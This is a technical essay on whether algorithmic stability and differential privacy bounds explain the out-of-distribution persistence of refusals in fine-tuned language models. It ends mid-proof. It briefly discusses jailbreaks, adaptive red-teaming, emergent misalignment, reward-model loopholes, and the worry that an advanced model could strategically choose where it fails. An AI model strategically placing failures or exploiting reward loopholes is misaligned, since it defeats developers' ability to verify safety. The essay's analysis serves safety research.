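# Does algorithmic stability explain when aligned behaviour generalizes out of distribution?

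## What stability, privacy and persistence of behaviour mean

A procedure for training machine-learning models is algorithmically stable if changing one example in its training data barely changes the resulting model. Researchers have studied stability since the 1970s because models can do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. Stable procedures largely avoid this failure, and theorems bound the gap in performance that remains. Differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, is a strong form of stability.

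AI developers have a related problem when they train language models to hold certain values and refuse certain requests, because they need that behaviour to last when a model receives inputs it wasn't prepared for. Making a system behave as its developers and users intend is usually called alignment. Whether the theorems about stability help explain when aligned behaviour lasts depends a good deal on definitions, since "stability" and "lasting" both have several meanings in the literature.

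### The setting

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The set has 10,000 prompts, and the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and each harmless one with a useful answer. We call one such pair z and the whole sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ), where n = 10,000. The theory assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution P, which is roughly an endless supply of prompts of the same kinds in the same proportions. The training algorithm A takes S and returns a model A(S). Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same S can give different models. Here A is only the fine-tuning step, and the starting model is a fixed part of it.

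*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) scores behaviour using test functions, which take an input and a model and return a number between 0 and 1. The obvious test function for the developer returns 1 if the prompt is harmful and the model complies, and 0 otherwise. Others can measure a model's error on one subgroup of inputs, or its loss on an input that an attack has altered.

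The generalization gap is the difference between a test function's average on the training data and its average on fresh data from P. If the compliance score averages 0.01 over the 10,000 training prompts and 0.04 over fresh ones, the gap is 0.03. Classical theory concerns this gap for one test function, the loss, which is the penalty that training reduces. Kulynych and colleagues define a stronger property, distributional generalization, which requires the gap to be small for every test function, on average over random draws of S and runs of A. A small gap does not by itself indicate good behaviour, since a model that complies with 40% of harmful requests in both the training data and fresh data has a gap of zero.

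### Three definitions of stability

Let S′ be S with one of its 10,000 examples replaced by a different one. The definitions differ in how they compare A(S) with A(S′).

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced uniform stability, building on results that Rogers, Devroye and Wagner obtained in the 1970s. Their version removes an example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, replace one instead and allow the algorithm to be random, which suits modern training. An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if, for every such S and S′ and every input z,

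|E[ℓ(A(S), z)] − E[ℓ(A(S′), z)]| ≤ β

where ℓ is the loss and E averages over the algorithm's randomness. The demand that this hold for every z is a strong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff also describe a weaker notion, error stability, which compares only the two models' average losses. Two models could each comply with 2% of harmful requests, a different 2%, and count as close. Uniform stability leaves no room for that, because the bound must hold prompt by prompt. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so that a sample ten times larger cuts the influence of one example tenfold.

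Total-variation (TV) stability compares the models themselves and leaves the loss out of it. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, require that for every set K of possible models,

|Pr[A(S) ∈ K] − Pr[A(S′) ∈ K]| ≤ ρ

K might be the set of all models that answer one particular question about nerve agents. If fine-tuning on S yields such a model 3% of the time and ρ is 0.05, fine-tuning on S′ yields one at most 8% of the time.

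Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities as well. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all S, S′ and K,

Pr[A(S) ∈ K] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ K] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the 3% could rise only to about 3.3%. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) gives 0.1 or less as a typical ε, with δ negligibly small. The property was originally meant to provide deniability, so that someone who inspects the result learns almost nothing about whether a given person's record was in the data. Bassily and colleagues stress that it is also useful when the data do not concern people, which is why it matters for a dataset of refusals.

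The strong definitions imply the weak ones. Kulynych and colleagues prove that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm is TV-stable with

ρ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

and that this value is the best possible. At δ = 0 it comes to 0.05 for ε = 0.1, to 0.46 for ε = 1, and to 0.999 for ε = 8. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the last figure is close to no constraint at all. (The ratio still has some force there: a set of models with a probability of one in a million on S′ stays below 0.3% on S.) An older and simpler bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, is already empty once ε passes 0.7.

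TV stability in turn implies uniform stability for any loss between 0 and 1, with β no larger than ρ. For a fixed prompt z, the expected loss is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. The models whose loss on z exceeds t form a set K, so replacing one training example changes that probability by at most ρ for every t, and the expected loss also changes by at most ρ. Bassily and colleagues prove more generally that anything computed from the output of a TV-stable or private algorithm without going back to the data, such as a model's reply to a prompt, is as stable as that output (the post-processing lemma).

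None of these implications holds in reverse. A deterministic algorithm might return weights that differ only in the ninth decimal place when one example changes. The losses hardly change, so β is tiny, but the probability of getting exactly the old weights drops from 1 to 0, so ρ is 1. Or take an algorithm that returns the same fixed model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one that outputs the first training example. It is TV-stable with ρ = 0.01. But if S′ has a different first example, the model that outputs the old one has probability 0.01 on S and zero on S′. No multiple of zero equals 0.01, so the algorithm is not private for any ε with δ = 0. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general proof and notes that TV stability with parameter ρ is the same as (0, ρ)-differential privacy.

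Some of the literature describes nearly all these notions as equivalent, but in a limited sense that Moran and colleagues call "weak" equivalence. If some algorithm can learn a given class of functions while satisfying one definition, then some algorithm, possibly a different one, can learn it while satisfying the other. A developer who has already run a particular algorithm therefore learns nothing about that run from the equivalence. Their "TV-stability" also differs from the property above, because it measures distance from a reference distribution over models rather than distance between A(S) and A(S′).

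Ordinary fine-tuning has no privacy guarantee. The standard private substitute is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the weights should move to reduce the loss on each one (the gradient), and moves the weights along the average. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, scaling down any that is longer than a limit C, to limit how much a single example can change the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C to mask each example's remaining effect.

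Each step weakens the privacy guarantee. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that k steps, each (ε, δ)-private, are together roughly (ε√k, kδ)-private. The bound for TV stability grows faster, in proportion to k, as Bassily and colleagues point out. For 100 steps at 0.01 each, ignoring δ and logarithmic factors, the privacy parameter reaches about 0.1, while the TV bounds add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. This is a large part of why people who only want stability still use privacy.

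### Changes to the data, the prompt and the weights

All three definitions concern changes to the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff write of "stability with respect to changes in the training set". Stability in this sense is easy to confuse with robustness to changes in the prompt and with parameter robustness, which is how little a trained model's loss changes when someone perturbs its weights. Some alignment papers call parameter robustness "stability" too. The comparisons below use θ for a trained model, z′ for an altered prompt and Δ for a small change to the weights.

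| Property | What changes | What stays fixed | Losses compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic stability | One training example | The prompt | ℓ(A(S), z) and ℓ(A(S′), z) |
| Prompt robustness | The prompt | The trained model | ℓ(θ, z) and ℓ(θ, z′) |
| Parameter robustness | The weights | The prompt | ℓ(θ, z) and ℓ(θ + Δ, z) |

Uniform stability holds for every prompt z, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. But the bound limits only how much two models differ on the same jailbreak, so it does not limit how much one model's behaviour differs between a jailbreak and the prompts it saw in training.

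A training algorithm can be perfectly stable and private yet produce a model whose behaviour changes when the prompt is slightly altered. For example, an algorithm could ignore its 10,000 training examples and always return the same model, which refuses a harmful request only if the request has an even number of characters. Replacing a training example changes nothing, so β, ρ, ε and δ are all zero, their best possible values. But adding a space to a harmful request that the model refuses makes it comply.

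### Four meanings of "the behaviour persists"

The weakest claim the developer could be making is that the model keeps refusing new harmful prompts drawn from P, the distribution that the training set came from. The generalization gap measures this, and the classic use of stability is to bound that gap.

Usually the developer cares more about prompts from some other distribution, Q. Suppose P consists of single English questions, but users of the finished model also write in Zulu or ask it to summarize long documents with instructions buried in them. This difference between training inputs and later ones is called a distribution shift. How much harm it does depends partly on coverage, the degree to which P includes the kinds of input found in Q. If one prompt in 200 from P is in Zulu, the sample contains about 50 Zulu prompts, but if none are, it contains no direct evidence about refusals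 in Zulu.

In adaptive red-teaming, people look for failures by choosing prompts in response to the model's answers. They reword a refused request, read the new reply and reword it again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what its developers trained it not to do. Because the prompts depend on the model under attack, no distribution fixed in advance describes them. The theory of adaptive data analysis covers adaptive questioning, and its transfer theorem relies on differential privacy, but it deals with questions about a fixed dataset rather than a trained model.

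The weights may also change, as when a customer fine-tunes the model on 500 examples of its own or the developer adds a new skill. The model may or may not keep its refusals afterwards. Sometimes the damage spreads well beyond the new data. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad bad behaviour. In all these cases, a second training algorithm runs on a second dataset, starting from the first model, which is a different change from swapping one of the original 10,000 examples.

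A model that succeeds in one sense may not succeed in the others. A model that refuses 99.9% of fresh harmful prompts from P may still comply with every harmful request in Zulu if P contains no Zulu. It may also fail against a patient attacker, who needs to find only one prompt that works.

### Why theory is wanted

Developers test for all of this, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda posted in August 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, starts from the fact that a training set determines behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Infinitely many functions fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. The institute regards most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution as "post-hoc stories" and wants quantitative theories that could have predicted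 those failures.

Several of UK AISI's open questions correspond to the meanings of persistence above. The institute asks when networks that appear aligned on the training distribution fail to generalize that alignment to novel situations, for example by leaking private information or producing deceptive outputs. It also asks how rapidly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether anyone can derive an upper bound on that rate. Finally, it asks for a bound on the jailbreak probability that remains after a developer takes precautions, such as instructing the model to check its own output. The institute says it knew of no prior work on the questions about forgetting and jailbreak probability.

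A model with a low average failure rate could still be unsafe. The alignment team at UK AISI expects guarantees from learning theory to cover all but a small fraction of cases. Standard theory treats the remaining cases as random draws from the data distribution, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model could strategically control where it fails.

To answer these questions, UK AISI looks mainly to inductive bias, meaning the preferences that the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data build into training. It does not propose algorithmic stability as the answer to any of them. For jailbreaks it suggests PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves a distribution over models from one chosen before seeing the data. It comes closest to stability when it asks whether a theory of training dynamics could predict how sensitive a model's weights are to its training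 data. When its alignment team writes of ["stability"](#), it means whether small perturbations to outputs upset a debate between AI systems, which is one proposed method of supervising them.

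## Theorems about new inputs of the same kind

Suppose the developer's fine-tuned model complies with 1% of the harmful prompts in its training set. A stability theorem limits how much worse the model can do, on average, on fresh prompts from P, the distribution that the training set came from.

The main alternative to stability is uniform convergence, which shows that average loss on the training data is close to average loss on new data for every model in some class. For a large network, the class includes models that memorise the whole training set, so the bounds are often too loose to use. Stability concerns only the models that the algorithm returns. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only other widely used technique for proving such bounds.

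### Swapping one example

Draw S from P as before, and draw one more pair z′ from P that the algorithm does not train on. For any position i, let S′ be S with z′ in place of zᵢ. The proof has four steps.

1. On average over draws, the loss on the i-th training pair is E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)], and the loss on a fresh pair is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].
2. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns S into S′ and zᵢ into z′, so E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S′), z′)].
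3. The expected difference between training loss and fresh loss is therefore E[ℓ(A(S′), z′)] − E[ℓ(A(S), z′)]. Both terms score the same pair, z′, using models whose training sets differ in one example.
4. By uniform stability, this difference is at most β in size. That is true for every position i, so it is also true of the average over all 10,000.

The result is

|E[training loss] − E[fresh loss]| ≤ β

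Hardt and colleagues give essentially this proof, adapted from Bousquet and Elisseeff. The idea is that a model can do better on its training examples than on fresh ones only because it trained on them, and with a stable algorithm, including any one example in training makes little difference.

Step 2 requires zᵢ and z′ to come from P. Suppose instead that the training prompts are in English and z′ is in Zulu. The exchange now produces a training set with 9,999 English prompts and one Zulu prompt, and E[ℓ(A(S′), z′)] is the expected loss on that Zulu prompt after training on it, which no longer equals the expected loss on the original training set. Step 4 is still valid, but it shows only that the developer's model responds to the Zulu prompt much as a model trained on that one prompt in place of an English one would, and both models might comply with it.

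Step 2 can also fail when all the prompts are of the same kind. Suppose the developer wrote 1,000 requests and reworded each one ten ways to reach 10,000. Every training prompt then has nine near-copies in the training set but a fresh request has none, so the two are not interchangeable. The developer can repair the proof by treating each group of ten as a single example. Replacing a group's ten prompts one at a time changes the loss by at most 10β, so the limit on the gap becomes 10β.

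The proof does not depend on which rule the model has learned. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that the definition of uniform stability does not favour any particular form of hypothesis. One algorithm might produce a model that refuses requests for dangerous help, and another might produce one that refuses any prompt containing one of 500 words. If the two rules agree on nearly all prompts from P, both algorithms can have the same β and the same small gap. The rules would disagree on prompts that P rarely or never produces.

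### From an average to a single training set

The swap bound averages over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. If the gap were 0.3 for half of those sets and −0.3 for the other half, the average gap would be zero. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of S, where η is small, such as 0.01.

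Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained one in 2002 from a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that depends on many independent inputs and changes only a little when one of them changes. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the gap by at most 2β + 1/n. It moves the fresh average by at most β and the training average by at most β, and the replaced example itself can add 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

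fresh loss − training loss ≤ β + (2β√n + 1/√n) · √(log(1/η)/2)

With n = 10,000, β = 1/n and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.046, which would be a useful limit. If β is instead 1/√n = 0.01, the dependence on β√n raises the right-hand side to about 3, which tells us nothing because two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. More data does not help when β = 1/√n, because β√n stays at 1 as n grows.

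In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), Feldman and Vondrak showed that this weakness came from the proof, not from stable algorithms themselves. They replaced β√n with √β and proved that the typical size of the gap (its root mean square) is of order β + 1/√n. That rules out the example with gaps of 0.3 and −0.3 whenever β is small and n is large. In a 2019 paper, they proved a high-probability bound that is linear in β apart from logarithmic factors.

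Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then removed one of those factors with a much shorter proof. They write n times the gap as a sum of n terms, one for each training example, with an error of at most 2βn. Each term averages to zero over random draws of its own example with the others held fixed, and replacing any one of the other examples changes it by at most 2β. Terms like these mostly cancel. The proof bounds their sum by splitting the examples into halves, quarters and so on down to single examples. Each level of splitting adds about βn to the bound, and there are about log n levels.

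Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (August 2026) removed the remaining log n in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, with a single estimate for all the levels. The table gives the whole sequence for a loss between 0 and 1.

| Source | Limit on the gap, up to a constant factor | If β = 1/√n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (β√n + 1/√n) · √log(1/η) | Does not shrink as n grows |
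| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√β + 1/√n) · √log(1/η) | Shrinks like n^(−1/4) |
| Their second paper, 2019 | β log²n + β log n · log(1/η) + √(log(1/η)/n) | Shrinks like n^(−1/2) · log²n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β log n · log(1/η) + √(log(1/η)/n) | Shrinks like n^(−1/2) · log n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β log(1/η) + √(log(1/η)/n) | Shrinks like n^(−1/2) |

These bounds leave little room for improvement. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs stable algorithms whose gap is of order β + 1/√n. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) matches the last row of the table at essentially every confidence level, using one regression problem in which every label is zero. The learner is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with n, but it shows that nobody can prove a better general bound from β and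 the range of the loss alone. Dewasurendra points out that a sharper guarantee for a particular training method has to use more information about it, such as the curvature of its loss.

The table leaves out large constant factors. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give theirs explicitly. With β = 1/√n and 99% confidence, their bound limits the gap to about 0.42 for a million examples and 0.04 for a hundred million, but it gives no limit for 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the 2002 bound is tighter than theirs for every β at which either is informative.

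A developer who only wants to know the failure rate on P can more easily set aside 1,000 harmful prompts and test the finished model on them once. The true rate then exceeds the measured one by at most 0.048, again with 99% confidence. This holds for any training algorithm, stable or not. Bousquet and colleagues acknowledge that a test set gives a very good estimate and present stability as a way to manage with little or no extra data. For alignment, the theorems are more useful for explaining why some training methods produce small gaps, and they can guide a developer's choice of method before there is a model to test.

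### How stable gradient descent is

To use these bounds, a developer needs a value of β for the training algorithm. Hardt and colleagues derived values for stochastic gradient descent, which DP-SGD modifies. They compare two runs, one on S and one on S′, that start from the same weights and go through the positions in the same random order. The runs are identical until the position where the two sets differ.

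Let αₜ be the step size at step t, and let L be an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient for any example. Each step uses one randomly chosen example, so both runs reach the differing example with probability 1/n. When they do, the distance between their weights grows by at most 2αₜL. At every other step, both runs use the same example but compute its gradient at slightly different weights, so the distance may grow or shrink depending on the shape of the loss.

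If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are not too large, these shared steps never increase the distance. The steps on the differing example then simply add up:

β ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

where T is the number of steps. With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, three passes through the data give β ≤ 0.06, and thirty passes give β ≤ 0.6. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at some minimum rate μ everywhere, the shared steps pull the two runs together. In that case β ≤ 2L²/(μn) for a suitable constant step size, however long training lasts.

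Neural networks have non-convex losses, and here a shared step can push the two runs apart. If b limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, the distance can grow by a factor of 1 + αₜb at each step. With b = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, a thousand steps could multiply a small difference by about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues get round this by requiring the step size to fall at least as fast as c/t, for some constant c. Usually the runs first meet the differing example late, when the steps have become small. Leaving out constants, the result is

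β ≲ T^(1 − 1/(bc + 1)) / n

The bound depends strongly on the product bc. With L = c = 1, b = 1 and 10,000 examples, the full formula gives β ≤ 0.05 after three passes. Raising b to 9 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that a model generalises well if gradient descent fits it in a reasonable amount of time. Their bound has no term for the number of weights and counts only the steps after the starting model, so a short alignment fine-tuning run on a very large model could in principle have a small β. But the bound requires step sizes that shrink much faster than those developers normally use. Under a c/t schedule, the step size at step 1,000 is a thousandth of its initial value, while a common linear schedule over 30,000 steps would still have it at about 97%. The limits L and b must also hold at all the weights that training might reach, which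 is hard to establish for a large network.

Several common techniques improve the bounds. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reduces b, while gradient clipping and dropout reduce L or its effective value. Averaging the weights over a training run with a convex loss halves the bound. If a developer takes any of these techniques too far, the model may learn too little. Longer training usually lowers the training loss but raises the bound on β, and the loss on fresh data depends on both.

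Another problem is that the last step of the argument uses L to turn a small difference in weights into a small difference in loss, while the developer cares more about whether the model complies. If the model always gives its most likely reply, a tiny change in the weights can switch it from refusing to complying, and no value of L bounds that change. If the model samples its replies at random, the probability of compliance varies smoothly with the weights, but the developer would need a new limit on how fast that probability changes, and another for every other behaviour of interest.

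### Every test function at once

Kulynych and colleagues avoid this by starting from TV stability. They prove that if a training algorithm is TV-stable with parameter ρ, its generalization gap is at most ρ for every test function, a property called distributional generalization. The only change to the swap proof is that ρ replaces β in step 4, because TV stability limits the change in any score between 0 and 1 just as it does for the loss. The bound holds whatever the shape of the loss, even for scores the developer didn't train on or think of before training.

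A test function takes the model as an input, so it can include an attack on that model. For example, it could run a fixed automated jailbreak on a prompt and return 1 if the model complies. With ρ = 0.05, if the jailbreak succeeds on 80% of the harmful training prompts on average, it succeeds on between 75% and 85% of fresh ones. Stability makes the success rate on training prompts a reliable estimate of the rate on fresh ones, but doesn't make the model any less vulnerable to the jailbreak.

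Another way to see why the theorem is so general is to imagine someone who sees the final model and one example, and has to guess whether the example was in the training set. Distributional generalization with parameter ρ means that this person's rate of correct "yes" answers can exceed the rate of false ones by at most ρ. Any behaviour with a large gap would help this person guess, so if ρ is small, no behaviour can have a large gap.

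Ordinary gradient descent has no useful value of ρ in general, but private algorithms are TV stable. The gap of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm is therefore at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) for every test function. An earlier bound, based on how much information the model contains about its training set, is ε when δ is zero. At ε = 1 the earlier bound is too weak to limit the gap, whereas the newer one limits it to 0.46.

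Suppose a private algorithm produces models that refuse 99% of the harmful prompts in their training sets, on average over draws of the data and runs of the algorithm. The theorem then guarantees a refusal rate of at least 99% minus ρ on fresh harmful prompts, averaged in the same way. The values in the table are for δ close to zero, and those in the last column are calculated differently.

| ε | Largest gap ρ | Guaranteed refusals, from ρ | Guaranteed refusals, from the privacy ratio |
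| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 94% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 53% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 8% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.999 | None | None |

The last column is higher because it uses privacy's limit on the ratio of two probabilities, which constrains rare events much more tightly than ρ does. Using the definition of privacy directly in step 4 of the swap proof gives

fresh failure rate ≤ e^ε · (training failure rate) + δ

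At ε = 1, a training failure rate of 1% can therefore become at most 2.7% on fresh prompts. Even ε = 8 gives some protection if failures in training are rare enough. The multiplier e^8 is about 3,000, so a training failure rate of one in 100,000 would become at most 3%. But the training failure rate must include the runs in which the privacy noise did a lot of damage, so a private algorithm may not be able to make it that low.

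Privacy also limits how much the model can learn from any one example. If only one training prompt concerns nerve agents and ρ is 0.05, a model that reliably refuses questions about them must have learned to refuse from the rest of the data or from its earlier training.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that, even for a small group of related prompts, TV stability limits the expected difference between the failure rate on the group's training prompts and on its fresh prompts to ρ. Without this result, if one prompt in 200 from P is in Zulu, a gap of 0.05 across all prompts could in principle hide a complete failure in Zulu, which makes up only 0.005 of the total. The swap proof applies within the group because a Zulu training prompt can be exchanged for a fresh Zulu prompt just as any other two prompts can. But if P contains no Zulu, there is nothing to exchange, and Zulu is covered only if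 the developer chooses data that includes it.

These guarantees are averages over many hypothetical training runs, and the sample size does not appear in them. A larger dataset helps only indirectly, by letting a private algorithm reach the same ε with less damage from noise. The average still places some limit on single runs. If the expected failure rate on fresh harmful prompts is at most 6%, as in the first row with ρ = 0.05, then at most one run in ten can have a failure rate above 60%. For stronger statements about single runs, Kulynych and colleagues cite a result by Bassily and colleagues that requires a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, that is about 1,400 examples times an unstated constant, so 10,000 may or may not be enough.

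### Bounds for preference training

So far the developer has trained on prompts with fixed answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The training set for this last stage contains only prompts, because the language model writes its own responses.

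In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply uniform stability to this stage. They score a model on each prompt by its expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. Under three assumptions, they prove that the average score on n training prompts differs from the average on fresh prompts by an amount of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors.

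They assume that training uses the true reward for every prompt and response, whereas in practice developers have only an estimate from human comparisons. They also assume that the true reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a fixed function φ computes from each prompt and response. The model they train multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of another weighted sum of the same features. The best possible model is therefore among those that training can reach.

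The third assumption, which Li and colleagues call feature coverage, is the central one. It concerns how the features vary across the responses that the model might give to each training prompt. If the responses vary in length, training can determine how the reward depends on length, but it cannot do the same for technical detail about weapons if no training prompt leads to responses that vary in how much of it they give. Averaging this variation over the training prompts gives a matrix V_S, which records the directions in feature space in which the responses vary. The assumption is that the features of every possible prompt and response lie in those directions, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

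The stability argument compares two training sets that differ in one prompt. Their average scores are nearly the same, so when training on one set stops, the resulting model has a gradient close to zero on the other. Li and colleagues show that a small gradient implies a small difference between the models' scores on every prompt, because the coverage assumption leaves no unexplored direction in which the models could differ much. This makes β of order n^(−1/2). The 2002 bound would not shrink as n grows for such a β, so the proof uses the later result by Bousquet and colleagues.

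The coverage assumption is very strong. As written, it must hold for every training set, even one that repeats the same prompt 10,000 times, where realistic features would hardly satisfy it. Assuming coverage only for most random draws of the training set would be more believable, but the proof would have to change because uniform stability is defined over all pairs of datasets. The hidden constant also depends on how evenly training covers the different directions, and it can be very large if some are barely covered.

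Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient methods, with an extra term that shrinks as training continues. Hardt and colleagues found the opposite for general non-convex losses, where longer training weakens the bound. The results differ because Li and colleagues' problem has a special form, in which further training brings the gradient closer to zero and a smaller gradient means greater stability. Matching the n^(−1/2) rate takes far more steps than is practical. With 10,000 prompts, the theorem requires 10⁸ steps if each step uses every prompt, and 10¹⁶ if each step uses only one.

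The theorem compares training prompts with fresh prompts from the same distribution. In the setup of Li and colleagues, the developer wants to maximise an average over prompts, and the training objective is the same average over a sample of those prompts. The setup has no second distribution for later use. Although feature coverage refers to every possible prompt, it assumes that training has already explored everything relevant about them, which is in doubt when prompts are unfamiliar. The experiments are simulations, in 24 and 32 dimensions for the main result, and do not involve language models. Li and colleagues warn that using the guarantees in safety-critical settings, where real preferences may not be linear, could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

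Assuming known rewards leaves out a problem that arises even when the prompts stay the same. As training changes the language model, the model may produce responses unlike any that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a second layer of generalization, because the reward model has to extrapolate to new styles, lengths, formats and loopholes. A reward model might learn that people tend to prefer longer answers, then give high scores to answers far longer than any in its data. A stability bound for the last stage of RLHF would show that a language model trained on those scores earns similar rewards on training and new prompts, even though the rewards would be wrong on both.

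Human feedback is also noisy. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bounds the error by tracking how the boundary between preferred and rejected responses moves over a limited number of training steps when some of the labels are wrong. This approach does not rely on stability.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, do include a learned model of preferences. They treat fine-tuning as a game in which two copies of a language model compete to give the response that people would prefer, and they modify the game to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose that replacing one example in the data changes the preference model's (risk-adjusted) outputs by at most ζ. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the language model at the game's equilibrium is then uniformly stable too, with

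β of order √|Y| · ζ/m

where |Y| is the number of possible responses and m measures how strongly the penalty for leaving the reference model holds the equilibrium in place. The expected generalization gap is at most β, as in the swap proof.

The paper's high-probability bound depends heavily on ζ, whose value is assumed here. If ζ shrinks like 1/n (the fast regime), the bound shrinks quickly as well. Horwitz and colleagues call that regime unrealistic in their setting because, although convex problems can achieve it, preference models built on deep networks typically reach only n^(−1/2). The non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues gives the same n^(−1/2) rate for a single pass through the data when bc = 1, and a slower one when bc is larger. At n^(−1/2), a hundred times more comparisons would reduce the influence of any one comparison only tenfold.

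The factor √|Y| is a more serious obstacle for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so √|Y| is about 10²³⁵, and no realistic value of ζ could offset it. The theorem can give a meaningful bound when a model chooses from a short list of responses, but a useful bound for a model that writes freely would need a further assumption about how similar responses relate to each other.

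## Theorems about questions chosen in response to earlier answers

A developer who tests a finished model once on 1,000 held-out prompts learns its failure rate to within about five percentage points. Developers often respond to the result by adjusting a filter or a system prompt, then test again on the same prompts. The adjusted system now depends on those prompts, so its scores on them can be misleading even if nobody trains on them directly.

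### A misleading majority vote

Suppose the developer wants a filter that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and has 10,000 labelled prompts to test it on. The developer generates 10,000 filters, each of which classifies every possible prompt at random. On the distribution P, every filter is right half the time. On the test prompts, chance moves the scores away from 50%, typically by half a percentage point. The developer reverses every filter that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 10,000 filters.

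After the reversals, the average filter scores 50.4% on the test prompts. This means that about 5,040 of the 10,000 filters vote correctly on a given test prompt, with a standard deviation of 50. The majority is wrong only when fewer than 5,000 vote correctly. That threshold is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the majority is wrong about 21% of the time and scores about 79% on the test prompts. On fresh prompts it scores 50%, because a reversed random filter is still random.

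Nearly all of the 10,000 individual scores were accurate to within two percentage points, but the vote's score was wrong by 29 points because the developer used the earlier scores to build the vote. If the developer had fixed all 10,001 questions before drawing the prompts, every score would have been within 2.6 points of the truth, with 95% confidence.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with numerical attributes instead of filters. The false correlation the analyst finds grows with the square root of the ratio of attributes to data points. The vote behaves the same way. With 100 filters it would score about 53% on the test prompts, and with 40,000 about 94%.

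### The transfer theorem

In adaptive data analysis, a question is a function q that gives each prompt a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a filter classifies the prompt correctly. Its true answer, q(P), is its average over P, and q(S) is its average on the sample. A program holds the sample and answers k questions, each of which may depend on all earlier answers.

Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem, which says that answers are accurate on P if they are accurate on the sample and differentially private. Bassily and colleagues then strengthened it. The version below comes from Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − η, all k answers are within τ of the sample averages, and that the whole exchange is (ε, δ)-private. Then for any positive numbers c and d, every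 answer satisfies

|answer − q(P)| ≤ τ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

except with probability at most η/c + δ/d. The terms c and d can be small because it costs little extra noise to make η and δ tiny.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the questioner chooses questions. By the post-processing lemma, anything computed from private answers is as private as the answers, including the next question. The proof by Jung and colleagues has four steps.

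1. Imagine that after the last answer someone discards the sample and draws a new one, S*, from the posterior, which is the distribution of samples given the record of questions and answers. Drawing a sample and then a record to go with it produces the same pairs, with the same probabilities, as drawing a record and then a sample to go with it. So S* and the record are distributed together exactly as S and the record were.
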